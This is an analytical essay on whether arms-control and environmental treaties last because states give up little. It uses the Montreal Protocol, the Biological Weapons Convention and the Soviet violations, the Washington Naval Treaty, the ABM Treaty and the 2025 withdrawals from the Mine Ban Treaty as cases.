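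Before the protocol, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents and 2.2 scientific articles a year. From 1988 to 1992, relative to the comparison chemicals, it appeared in about 21 more patents a year, an increase of almost 400 percent, and about 13 more articles a year, an increase of more than 500 percent. These estimates match those in Dugoua's 2021 working paper. The final version, Dugoua (2025), was published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

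Many patents mention several substitutes, so counting each molecule separately counts some patents more than once. Dugoua also treats the 14 as a single group and compares it with a weighted mix of pollutants that closely matches the group's record before the protocol. The increase is then smaller, at about 135 percent for patents, or 84 more a year, and 177 percent for articles. This is the safer estimate of the total effect.

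These comparisons assume that the groups would have kept following similar trends without the protocol, which is hard to check. The difference-in-differences groups followed similar trends before 1987 partly because Dugoua chose chemicals that did, so the match is weak evidence for that assumption. The scientific findings of 1985 and 1988 also alarmed the public at about the same time as the protocol. To see whether consumer pressure explains the increase in patents, Dugoua looks separately at six substitutes with only industrial uses, such as precision cleaning. Patents rose sharply for almost all of them, so consumer pressure is an unlikely cause. But the scientific findings could also have led companies to expect national bans with or without a treaty.

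The study also does not separate the effect of the agreement from that of the laws that followed it. It estimates the combined effect of the protocol, the later amendments and the national laws that implemented them, compared with a world that had only limited national measures. If the United States would have regulated CFCs on its own, as Barrett's argument implies, some of the research would have happened anyway. The study is therefore strong evidence that restricting CFCs led to substitutes, but weaker evidence that this required an international agreement. Dugoua would reply that the protocol restricted all the main competitors at once. A company facing a ban in only one country would have had less reason to invest, because its foreign rivals could have kept selling CFCs.

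It is unlikely that the companies had all developed substitutes earlier and kept them secret. If they had, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed, but monthly figures show a gradual rise. DuPont and Allied, another large producer, probably did have a head start, since within weeks they filed some patents that other inventors later cited often. But 87 percent of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents.

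Patent data also omit much of what replaced CFCs. C2ES estimates that recycling, lower emissions and methods that avoid such chemicals have replaced up to 85 percent of ozone-depleting substances. These solutions typically have no patents. Dugoua agrees that large early cuts were easy, but her evidence concerns the harder uses, especially refrigeration and air conditioning, where a complete phaseout required new molecules.

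### Cheaper because of the restraint

In Barrett's model, the cost of restraint never changes. Dugoua suggests that it falls as countries cut more, because companies that have to replace a chemical learn to do it better. Suppose governments will accept cuts that cost up to $2 per kilogram. Replacing the first half of their CFCs costs $1 per kilogram and replacing the second half costs $5, so they agree to give up only the first half. Companies now expect the market for CFCs to shrink, so they look for better replacements. A few years later, replacing the rest costs $1.50 per kilogram, and governments agree to a full ban. Somebody who saw only the final price would think the ban had always been cheap.

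The real negotiations followed a similar course. Diplomats failed to agree on a full ban in 1987, then adopted one in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992. Evidence from before the treaty also suggests that people expected limits to be expensive. A 1983 study estimated that holding production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. But a refrigerator contains so little of the chemical that even a tenfold price would add only a few dollars to its cost.

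Giving up CFCs in 1996 was therefore cheap partly because of the treaty, so the protocol is a weaker example of easy restraint than it is usually taken to be. But this does not refute the necessity version of the claim, because at each stage governments accepted only cuts that they expected to be affordable. The 1987 text set a cut of one half by 1998, and a large enough majority of the parties could have called off that step. Nobody accepted a ruinous loss in the hope that research would reduce it. The protocol shows only that an activity too valuable to give up today may become cheap enough to give up later, if a modest limit first gives companies a reason to look for alternatives.

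CFCs were unusually well suited to replacement. Chemists already had a short list of molecules to try. People wanted cold food and cool rooms and did not care which gas produced them. The companies that lost sales of CFCs were also well placed to sell the replacements, which weakened their opposition to a ban. Where people value an activity for itself, or for the advantage it gives them over a rival, a ban might prompt research without producing an acceptable substitute.

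### Illegal CFC-11

By 2010 the ban on making CFCs covered developing countries as well, apart from exempt uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since about 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so somebody was probably making more of it.

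In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Monitoring stations cover only part of the world, so the source of the rest is uncertain. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11 in foam. Some said they preferred it because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

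China stepped up inspections. Montzka and colleagues later found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China also returned to about their earlier level.

This episode counts against the sufficiency version of the claim, that restraint holds whenever states give up little. China had a legal substitute for CFC-11 and gave up very little by banning CFC-11, yet factories there released thousands of tonnes of it. The evidence is limited, because the production was illegal in China and no public evidence shows that the government approved of it. But a company can save money by cheating even when its state gives up very little, so an easy agreement may still need policing.

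The parties' own reports had shown nothing wrong, but CFC-11 mixes through the atmosphere, so scientists could detect the new emissions without relying on those reports or entering a Chinese factory. They still took about six years from the start of the increase to publish the finding.

### Compliance today and the limits on HFCs

Countries have largely complied with the protocol, and none has withdrawn. By 2015 the parties had phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (Seidel and Ye, 2015). In the most serious open failure, Russia missed the 1996 phase-out deadline after the Soviet collapse. Foreign donors helped pay to close its CFC plants, which stopped production in 2000. Scientists in a UN-backed 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

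Some emissions continue because the rules allow them. In 2023 Luke Western and colleagues reported that emissions of five less common CFCs had risen between 2010 and 2020. They suspected that part of the increase came from factories that release CFCs while making other chemicals, including HFCs. The exclusion for such uses made the original ban easier to accept, but it left a source of pollution that the protocol does not fully control.

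The substitutes also caused problems. HCFCs still contain some chlorine, so governments scheduled their phaseout too. HFCs contain none, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed to limit them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which took effect in 2019. Most industrial countries had to cut their HFCs to 60 percent of a baseline from 2024, and must reach 30 percent from 2029 and 15 percent from 2036. Most developing countries began with a freeze in 2024, while India and several others start in 2028. More than 160 parties had ratified the amendment by 2025, including the United States, China and India.

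Industrial countries gave up little at Kigali. The amendment does not require anyone to stop using HFCs entirely, and it allows exemptions. American chemical companies already had replacements to sell and lobbied for ratification. Developing countries were less sure of the cost, because some of the replacements were patented. Seidel and Ye recommend that estimates of the Multilateral Fund's needs continue to include possible licensing fees, while C2ES expects unpatented alternatives to hold prices down.

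The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not joined does not take effect until 2033. Most countries have therefore joined before facing any penalty for staying out, which suggests that they expected the early cuts to be cheap, although some may have joined in anticipation of the ban. The industrial countries' deeper cuts in 2029 will also come before the ban, so they will be a better test of whether countries keep the agreement once it costs them more.

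## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the day it took effect. This was a breach by a government, unlike the illegal CFC-11 production in China, where factories broke their own country's law. American officials thought the treaty required almost no sacrifice, so it is a good test of the sufficiency version of the claim, that a regime will hold if states give up little.

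The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, but it allows defensive research and peaceful work with germs, such as making vaccines. More than 180 states belong.

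The convention has no verification system. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto that Russia now holds. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the original British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

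### The American decision of 1969

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the treaty existed. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons that spring, according to the State Department's document guide *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon says in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969, Public Papers of the Presidents) that there had been no such review for more than fifteen years.

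In October 1969 the National Security Council staff summarized the findings and concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Commanders could not reliably predict the effects or confine them to a target. Retaliating in kind would be slow, because the United States would first have to detect the attack and then wait for its own weapons to make people ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, biological weapons would probably be redundant, since both sides would already be using nuclear weapons against each other's populations.

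The United States therefore already had a substitute in its nuclear arsenal, which the convention would not restrict. The staff saw a possible advantage only in using incapacitating weapons against a poorly prepared enemy who could not retaliate. Every agency opposed keeping a full biological capability, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The staff first wrote in their summary that all agencies agreed to limit the program to defensive research, but someone added "except JCS" by hand.

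The same review reached a different conclusion about chemical weapons, which act quickly and are useful on a battlefield. Laird's office wanted to keep enough of them to retaliate, and Nixon renounced only their first use. He also abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare" in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) so that officials would treat the two programs separately. States did not agree to a full ban on chemical weapons until 1993, in a treaty that provided for inspectors. Of the two weapons, the government gave up the one it valued less, which supports the contributory version of the claim, that restraint is more likely when the thing given up has little value.

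The staff also judged that keeping lethal biological weapons would do unacceptable political damage. The United States faced criticism at home and abroad for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and Nixon may have hoped that giving up one unpopular weapon would quiet some of it.

He also had reason to worry that other countries might want biological weapons. The staff described the weapons as relatively inexpensive and thought that virtually any industrial country could make them. They would be most valuable to a country that could not afford nuclear weapons, and a large American program gave such countries reason to think they were worth having. The United States could hope to discourage others by ending its program. The benefit was avoided harm, and unusually, the United States could obtain some of it by acting alone.

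### The dispute over the field tests

Nixon told the public that biological weapons had unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false" in *Biological warfare*, his review in Issues in Science and Technology of *The Biology of Doom*, Ed Regis's history of the American program. Tucker argues that extensive field tests had shown the weapons to be fairly predictable and able to kill on a large scale. Nixon had also warned of global epidemics, but nothing in the American stockpile spread from person to person. Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon was deliberately misleading other countries by implying that a "poor man's atomic bomb" was not worth the effort.

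Regis agrees that biological weapons kill efficiently but calls them "exceedingly poor weapons". He argues that weapons win wars through a visible display of force that shocks the enemy into surrender, whereas disease is silent and slow. Tucker replies that an invisible threat may be even more frightening. He thinks states have refrained from using these weapons largely because people have long found poison and disease repugnant. Regis rejects that explanation because he thinks dying of an infection is no worse than dying of a bullet wound.

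The argument is hard to settle from Regis's book, which has no endnotes. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were best placed to explain the decision, but neither mentions it in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

If Tucker is right about the tests, one of the staff's reasons for dismissing the weapons was wrong. But their argument that the weapons were redundant would still hold, because even a reliable way to kill a city's population adds little to an arsenal that can already destroy the city. The staff's summary was classified top secret, so its low estimate of the weapons could not have been propaganda for foreign governments. Officials may have misjudged the weapons, but they seem to have believed they were giving up little.

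That belief helps explain why the convention has no inspectors. The United States was disarming anyway, so it had less need to bargain for the right to inspect Soviet laboratories. In Coe and Vaynman's model, though, light inspection is enough only if the other side has little temptation to cheat.

### The Soviet program

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, its Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program, which had existed since 1928. By Leitenberg's count, the enlarged program had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. The ministries of defense, agriculture and health ran some of them, and Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organization, ran others. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production if the leadership expected a major war with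 the United States, and together they could have started making thousands of tons within a year of the order. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes the program as by far the largest and most sophisticated in any country.

The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, so the argument that convinced Washington should have convinced Moscow too. Leitenberg and Zilinskas worked on the question for about a decade and interviewed about a dozen scientists from the program, but could not establish why the government wanted biological weapons or when it might have used them. The bombs and sprayers the Soviet military produced could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

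Two features of the Soviet program suggest possible answers. A small group of senior scientists, officers and officials from the military-industrial commission kept it going, and they may have valued it more than the country's political leaders did. The program also aimed to exploit molecular genetics, which was just emerging when the United States gave up its weapons. Soviet scientists may have been thinking about what biological weapons could become, rather than the weapons American officials had judged in 1969.

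### What Moscow believed about American compliance

The Soviet government may also have thought that the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons program. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

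According to the FAS summary, the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended. Leitenberg concluded in 2014, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He adds that Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American program could be operating. He also found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he obtained, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

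If Soviet leaders did believe that the Americans were cheating, they would have expected the convention to prevent little harm. They would have seen their own program as a way to keep up, and inspections might have reassured them.

### How the secret came out

Western governments knew little about the Soviet program for years. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence on it in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

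In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Soviet program's main research institutes, defected to Britain. By then the program had been breaking the convention for more than fourteen years. According to FAS, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Scientists took about six years to find the illegal CFC-11 in the air, but a closed laboratory gives off no comparable signal.

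Britain and the United States pressed Moscow about its biological weapons program mostly in private. Their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg reports that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the program and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure and promised to abolish it. That September Russia agreed to give British and American visitors access to the defense ministry's biological sites, but talks on the arrangements had broken down by 1996.

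The civilian laboratories opened up, and foreign aid helped convert them to peaceful work. But in 2014 the defense ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and Leitenberg wrote that nobody knew whether or when the weapons program had ended. Russia has since returned to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive program.

### An agreement that survives and one that is kept

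If the Soviet Union would have given up as little by complying as the American analysis implies, then giving up little is not enough to make restraint last. Soviet leaders undoubtedly approved of the cheating, whereas in the CFC-11 case it is uncertain whether the country's leaders did.

Defenders of the sufficiency version can reply that Moscow wanted the weapons more than Washington did. Some evidence for this goes beyond the program's existence. The proposal Soviet leaders discussed in 1986 would have destroyed the stockpiles but kept everything else. In January 1992 military officials advised Yeltsin to continue the program, but they had run it and had their own interest in keeping it. The relevant Russian archives are closed, so outsiders cannot say what Brezhnev thought the weapons would add to his nuclear arsenal.

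This reply also weakens the low-value explanation for other agreements. If two nuclear superpowers could value the same weapon so differently, American documents are weak evidence of what the other parties were giving up. Much of the evidence that bases in Antarctica and bombs in orbit had little value is also American.

The convention's lack of inspection matters however much or little biological weapons are worth, because even a state that would gain little from them may still build them if nobody can detect it.

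American behavior fits the low-value explanation much better. When the United States learned how large the Soviet program was, it did not leave the convention or start making biological weapons again. If it had been refraining only in exchange for Soviet restraint, it would have had good reason to do both. It had given up the weapons before there was a treaty, and Soviet cheating did not make them more useful to it.

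The convention has been in force for more than fifty years, and no party has withdrawn. An agreement *survives* as long as it remains in force and its parties stay in it, but the parties *keep* it only if they do what it requires. From 1975 to 1992, the convention survived even though the Soviet Union, and then Russia, did not keep it. Secret cheating can even help an agreement survive, because a state that openly withdraws alerts its rivals and may lose the benefit of their restraint. Where parties cannot check on one another, a treaty's age is therefore weak evidence that its parties have shown restraint.

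### The failed protocol and the present talks

The discovery of the Soviet program was one reason the parties tried to add verification in the 1990s. They negotiated a protocol under which states would declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft. It argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats but would put American defensive research and companies' trade secrets at risk.

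This was a version of Coe and Vaynman's dilemma about inspection, with commercial secrets at stake as well as military ones. Inspection was unacceptable even though the weapon had little value, because the same laboratories and methods serve a valuable civilian industry. The Bush administration also rejected the Kyoto climate agreement and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so it may have been hostile to such commitments in general.

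Formal talks on verification did not resume until 2022, when the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a report by the British analyst Richard Guthrie, describes the group's meeting in August 2026. Delegates had agreed on most of the text, including nearly all the points on verification. But those points concern what future discussions of verification might cover, so agreeing on them would not create an inspection system. The other main proposals would set up one body to review new science and another to help countries use biology peacefully.

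The group's last session before its mandate ends is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that individual delegates, though not whole delegations, are already wondering whether a different forum might work better. He considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice.

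Even without inspectors, the convention may have done some good. CBW Events notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Tucker thinks many more states would have pursued them if the United States had not made them less legitimate. Both may be right, but a weapon most governments did not want would have spread slowly even without a treaty.

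### Advances in biology

Many specialists think new science is making biological weapons more dangerous. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that the threats now include AI-enabled risks and attacks on agriculture and equipment. NTI, an American security nonprofit, says in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that accelerating advances have brought the convention to a "defining test".

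Biological weapons can become more dangerous without becoming more valuable to governments. If terrorists can do more harm with biology, governments have more reason to want strict controls. But progress that made the weapons more predictable would weaken one of the objections American officials raised in 1969. At least one government has shown interest. In 2012 Vladimir Putin included "genetic" weapons in a list of new weapons that Russia should develop, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that Putin had neither withdrawn nor clarified the remark.

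Better biological weapons might still be redundant for a country with nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons has no such substitute, so the value of what it gives up under the convention could rise faster. If it changed its mind about the convention, it would have good reason to cheat in secret rather than withdraw, and the list of parties would stay the same.

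## Naval limits, missile defence and landmines

States have openly left the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. If restraint lasts because states give up little, what they gave up under each treaty should have become more valuable before they left. But a state could also leave because its rivals' restraint no longer protects it from as much harm.

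### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 governments ranked navies by their battleships, and the United States, Britain and Japan had all ordered more. On 6 February 1922 those three, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited each country's *capital ships* (battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battle cruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, no country could start a new capital ship for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also capped aircraft carriers.

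The parties gave up ships they were already paying for. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 15 unfinished capital ships on which the United States had spent more than $330 million. The United States eventually finished two, turned two into carriers and scrapped the rest. Britain canceled four battle cruisers it had just ordered. Japan abandoned a plan for a fleet built around eight new battleships and eight new battle cruisers.

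The five powers also saved a lot of money. US naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, although demobilization after the First World War accounts for part of the drop. Japan's navy had been taking nearly a third of the national budget. These savings reduced the forgone value, since a battleship is worth only what it adds beyond its cost. Any of the five could have saved money by stopping construction on its own, but it would then have fallen behind the others, a danger the treaty removed.

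Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the treaty because he thought Japan could not win a building race against the United States and would end up with less than the treaty's 60 percent of American strength if it tried. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji, believed Japan needed 70 percent to defend itself. Both men thought battleships were important. The United States made the lower ratio easier to accept by promising not to build new fortifications in Guam or the Philippines.

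Jacobson (1984) argues in *The Crisis in Arms Control* that states are very unlikely to accept an agreement that significantly changes the distribution of military power, but may accept one that lowers everyone's forces while preserving that distribution. The Washington naval ratios roughly followed the existing balance. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could give up a valuable weapon together without either becoming weaker relative to the other.

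The United States may have given up less than it appeared to. Congress was increasingly unwilling to pay for the ships, so the country might never have finished all of them. This is less plausible for Japan, whose parliament had agreed in 1920 to fund its naval program.

### Cruisers and cheating

The treaty left the parties a partial substitute in cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could have. All five navies began building cruisers up to the limit. Carriers under 10,000 tons did not count toward the tonnage totals either, so Japan designed one, the *Ryūjō*. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on overall limits for cruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan set them in London in 1930, along with limits on destroyers and submarines, and closed the exemption for small carriers.

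Navies also built ships that were heavier than the rules allowed. Downs and colleagues call the Washington treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement ever devised, and the one with the most compliance problems. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed close to 36,000 tons. The limit for converted ships was 33,000, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed another 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Downs and colleagues also list the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than Japan announced, but Japan began building her in November 1937, after the treaty had ended.

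Downs and colleagues use these cases to argue against the managerial school, which blames most violations on vague texts or a lack of means to comply. The treaty left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which helped Japan build on Pacific islands it had promised not to fortify. But unclear wording doesn't explain building a cruiser 20 percent over the weight limit. They cite Robert Kaufman, a historian of the naval agreements, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics inhibited its response to the ones it knew about.

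The cheating was still small compared with the restraint. An extra 2,000 tons on a cruiser did not replace the battleships Japan had given up, and no party secretly built a capital ship while the treaty was in force. Shipyards are hard to hide, and a battleship takes years to build, so a rival would have had time to respond.

### Why Japan left

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would terminate the treaty. Under its terms, the notice ended the treaty for all five parties on 31 December 1936, just under fifteen years after they signed it.

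Japan was giving up more by then than in 1922. It had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, and a fleet that could keep the United States out of the western Pacific would help it hold that territory. The London agreement had also limited the cruisers and submarines that partly made up for Japan's having fewer battleships. Many Japanese officers objected to the London agreement more strongly than they had to the Washington one, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, a few months after the signing.

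In 1933 and 1934 a new navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced out many of the senior officers who supported the treaties. The same fleet may therefore have seemed more valuable partly because different admirals were judging it.

The harm that the treaty helped Japan avoid also seemed small to its admirals. For most of the time the treaty was in force, the United States built well below its limits, so Japan might have expected American restraint to continue without a treaty. That expectation became less reasonable after March 1934, when Congress authorized a fleet of full treaty size. But the admirals planned to offset American numbers with giant battleships, which they thought the United States would not match because ships that large could not fit through the Panama Canal. They underestimated the American response. In July 1940 Congress approved a 70 percent expansion of the fleet.

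The naval treaty therefore fits the contributory version of the claim, though a change in Japan's leadership also helped end it. It doesn't refute the necessity version, because it didn't last the few decades needed to count as durable. But for more than a decade states did give up weapons they prized, which low value cannot explain.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, the same day as the first SALT agreement. It limited defenses against long-range missiles. Each country could protect two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol signed in July 1974 reduced this to one area. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

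Jacobson explains that the treaty deliberately left both countries open to retaliation. Neither government was likely to start a nuclear war if it was sure to suffer a devastating strike in return. A defense that seemed effective would have given the other side a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it. Each country's restraint therefore spared the other some harm.

The United States and the Soviet Union also gave up little in the ABM Treaty, because the available defenses were poor. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, whose explosions could blind the defender's own guidance radars. An attacker could add warheads or decoys more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors. Jacobson adds that neither side could be fully confident in such a system because neither had tested one in flight with a nuclear warhead, and the 1963 partial test ban prevented such tests.

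The United States did not keep even the defense that the treaty allowed. Its one site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the Army shut down the interceptors a few months later. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The treaty did not require the American closure, so the closure is good evidence that the United States placed little value on the site. But it is only partial evidence of how little the country gave up under the treaty, because 100 interceptors in North Dakota were worth much less than the nationwide defense that the treaty prohibited.

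In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense research program that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, he gave up the chance of an agreement on very deep nuclear cuts because Gorbachev insisted on confining the program to the laboratory. His administration also tried to reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to permit tests of new technologies, over strong objections in the Senate. Reagan did not withdraw from the treaty, but staying in required him to give up little for the time being, because the treaty allowed research and the program had nothing ready to deploy.

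The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one in the interior could help guide interceptors. Soviet officials admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He argued that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with small numbers of missiles. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. A defense that would have been useless against thousands of Soviet warheads might stop a handful of North Korean ones. The technology had also changed. The new interceptors were designed to destroy a warhead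 by colliding with it, without a nuclear explosion, and they had hit their target in three of five tests before Bush gave notice.

The missile defence treaty fits the explanation that restraint lasted because little was given up better than the naval treaty does. Restraint lasted thirty years while defences hardly worked, and ended when they began to look useful. Three hits in scripted tests did not prove that the system would work in a war, but the United States had to decide based on what it expected, and it wanted to be free to test and build.

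The harm avoided by keeping the treaty had also fallen by 2001. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia could not afford a nationwide defense, so the United States had little to fear from releasing Russia from the treaty. Russia responded mildly. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, and Russia then abandoned START II, a treaty on long-range missiles that had never taken effect. Leaving the treaty in 1975 would have been riskier, even if the interceptors had worked. The Bush administration's general dislike of such agreements may also have contributed to the withdrawal, as with the biological weapons protocol.

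### The Mine Ban Treaty

Governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, in Oslo in September 1997, and it took effect in 1999. It forbids parties to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Parties must also destroy their stocks and clear these mines from their land. They may keep anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by remote control. The treaty therefore leaves armies some substitutes, though the two sides of the recent debate disagree about how good these are.

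Many of the states that relied most on mines never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas. The United States also stayed out, although President Clinton had been an early supporter of a ban. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that Washington thought it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. Elsewhere, it behaved much like a party to the treaty for two decades. It used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and gave none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

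The treaty's early record looks better than it was because the states with the most to lose were largely absent. Finland is a partial exception. It shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometers with Russia and had long planned to defend that border with mines, so it did not join until 2012, after giving its army time to find replacements. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012.

No country left the landmine treaty for more than 25 years. In June 2025, Tomiko Ichikawa, the Japanese diplomat then president of the treaty's annual meeting, confirmed that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were the first parties to withdraw (Ichikawa (2025), in *Statement by the 22MSP President*). Two more followed within two months.

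| | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

### What the departing governments wanted

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and has used antipersonnel mines there extensively. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the treaty. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025).

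Of the governments that gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty, Latvia claimed most directly that mines have no substitute. Its foreign minister wrote in the country's notice, the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), that mines, combined with other weapons, provide defense capabilities that "cannot be replaced by alternative solutions". Finland said in its notice, the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), that it was bringing mines back because it needed to prepare for long and large-scale warfare. Poland objected in its notice, the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), to the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Estonia's foreign minister also opposed limits that the adversary does not observe, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

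Russia had never been a party, however, so the asymmetry had existed since these countries joined. They had accepted it when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. The value of a minefield to a country depends on how well the mines work and how likely an attack across the mined border is. The war made an attack much more likely and may also have changed opinions about how well mines work.

People disagree about whether the mines work as well as the departing governments believe. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, deputy head of the Polish parliament's defense committee, says Ukraine used almost three million antipersonnel mines early in the invasion and significantly delayed the Russians, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International counters that nobody presented data during the Polish debate showing that the mines had held back Russian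 troops. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, which reports his comments, also mentions military experts who credit several layers of obstacles rather than these mines in particular.

The figure of three million is hard to reconcile with ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by campaigners against mines and cluster munitions. The survey found growing signs of Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025 but could not establish its scale. For the low-value explanation, though, what the governments believed matters most, and their plans to acquire mines suggest that they meant what they said. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year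 high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

Estonia may have left the landmine treaty more to have the option of acquiring mines than to acquire them. Estonia (2025) told the other parties that its exit was a "limited and proportionate response". In November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) did not list Estonia among the former parties that were producing mines or planned to produce or acquire them.

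### Ukraine's suspension

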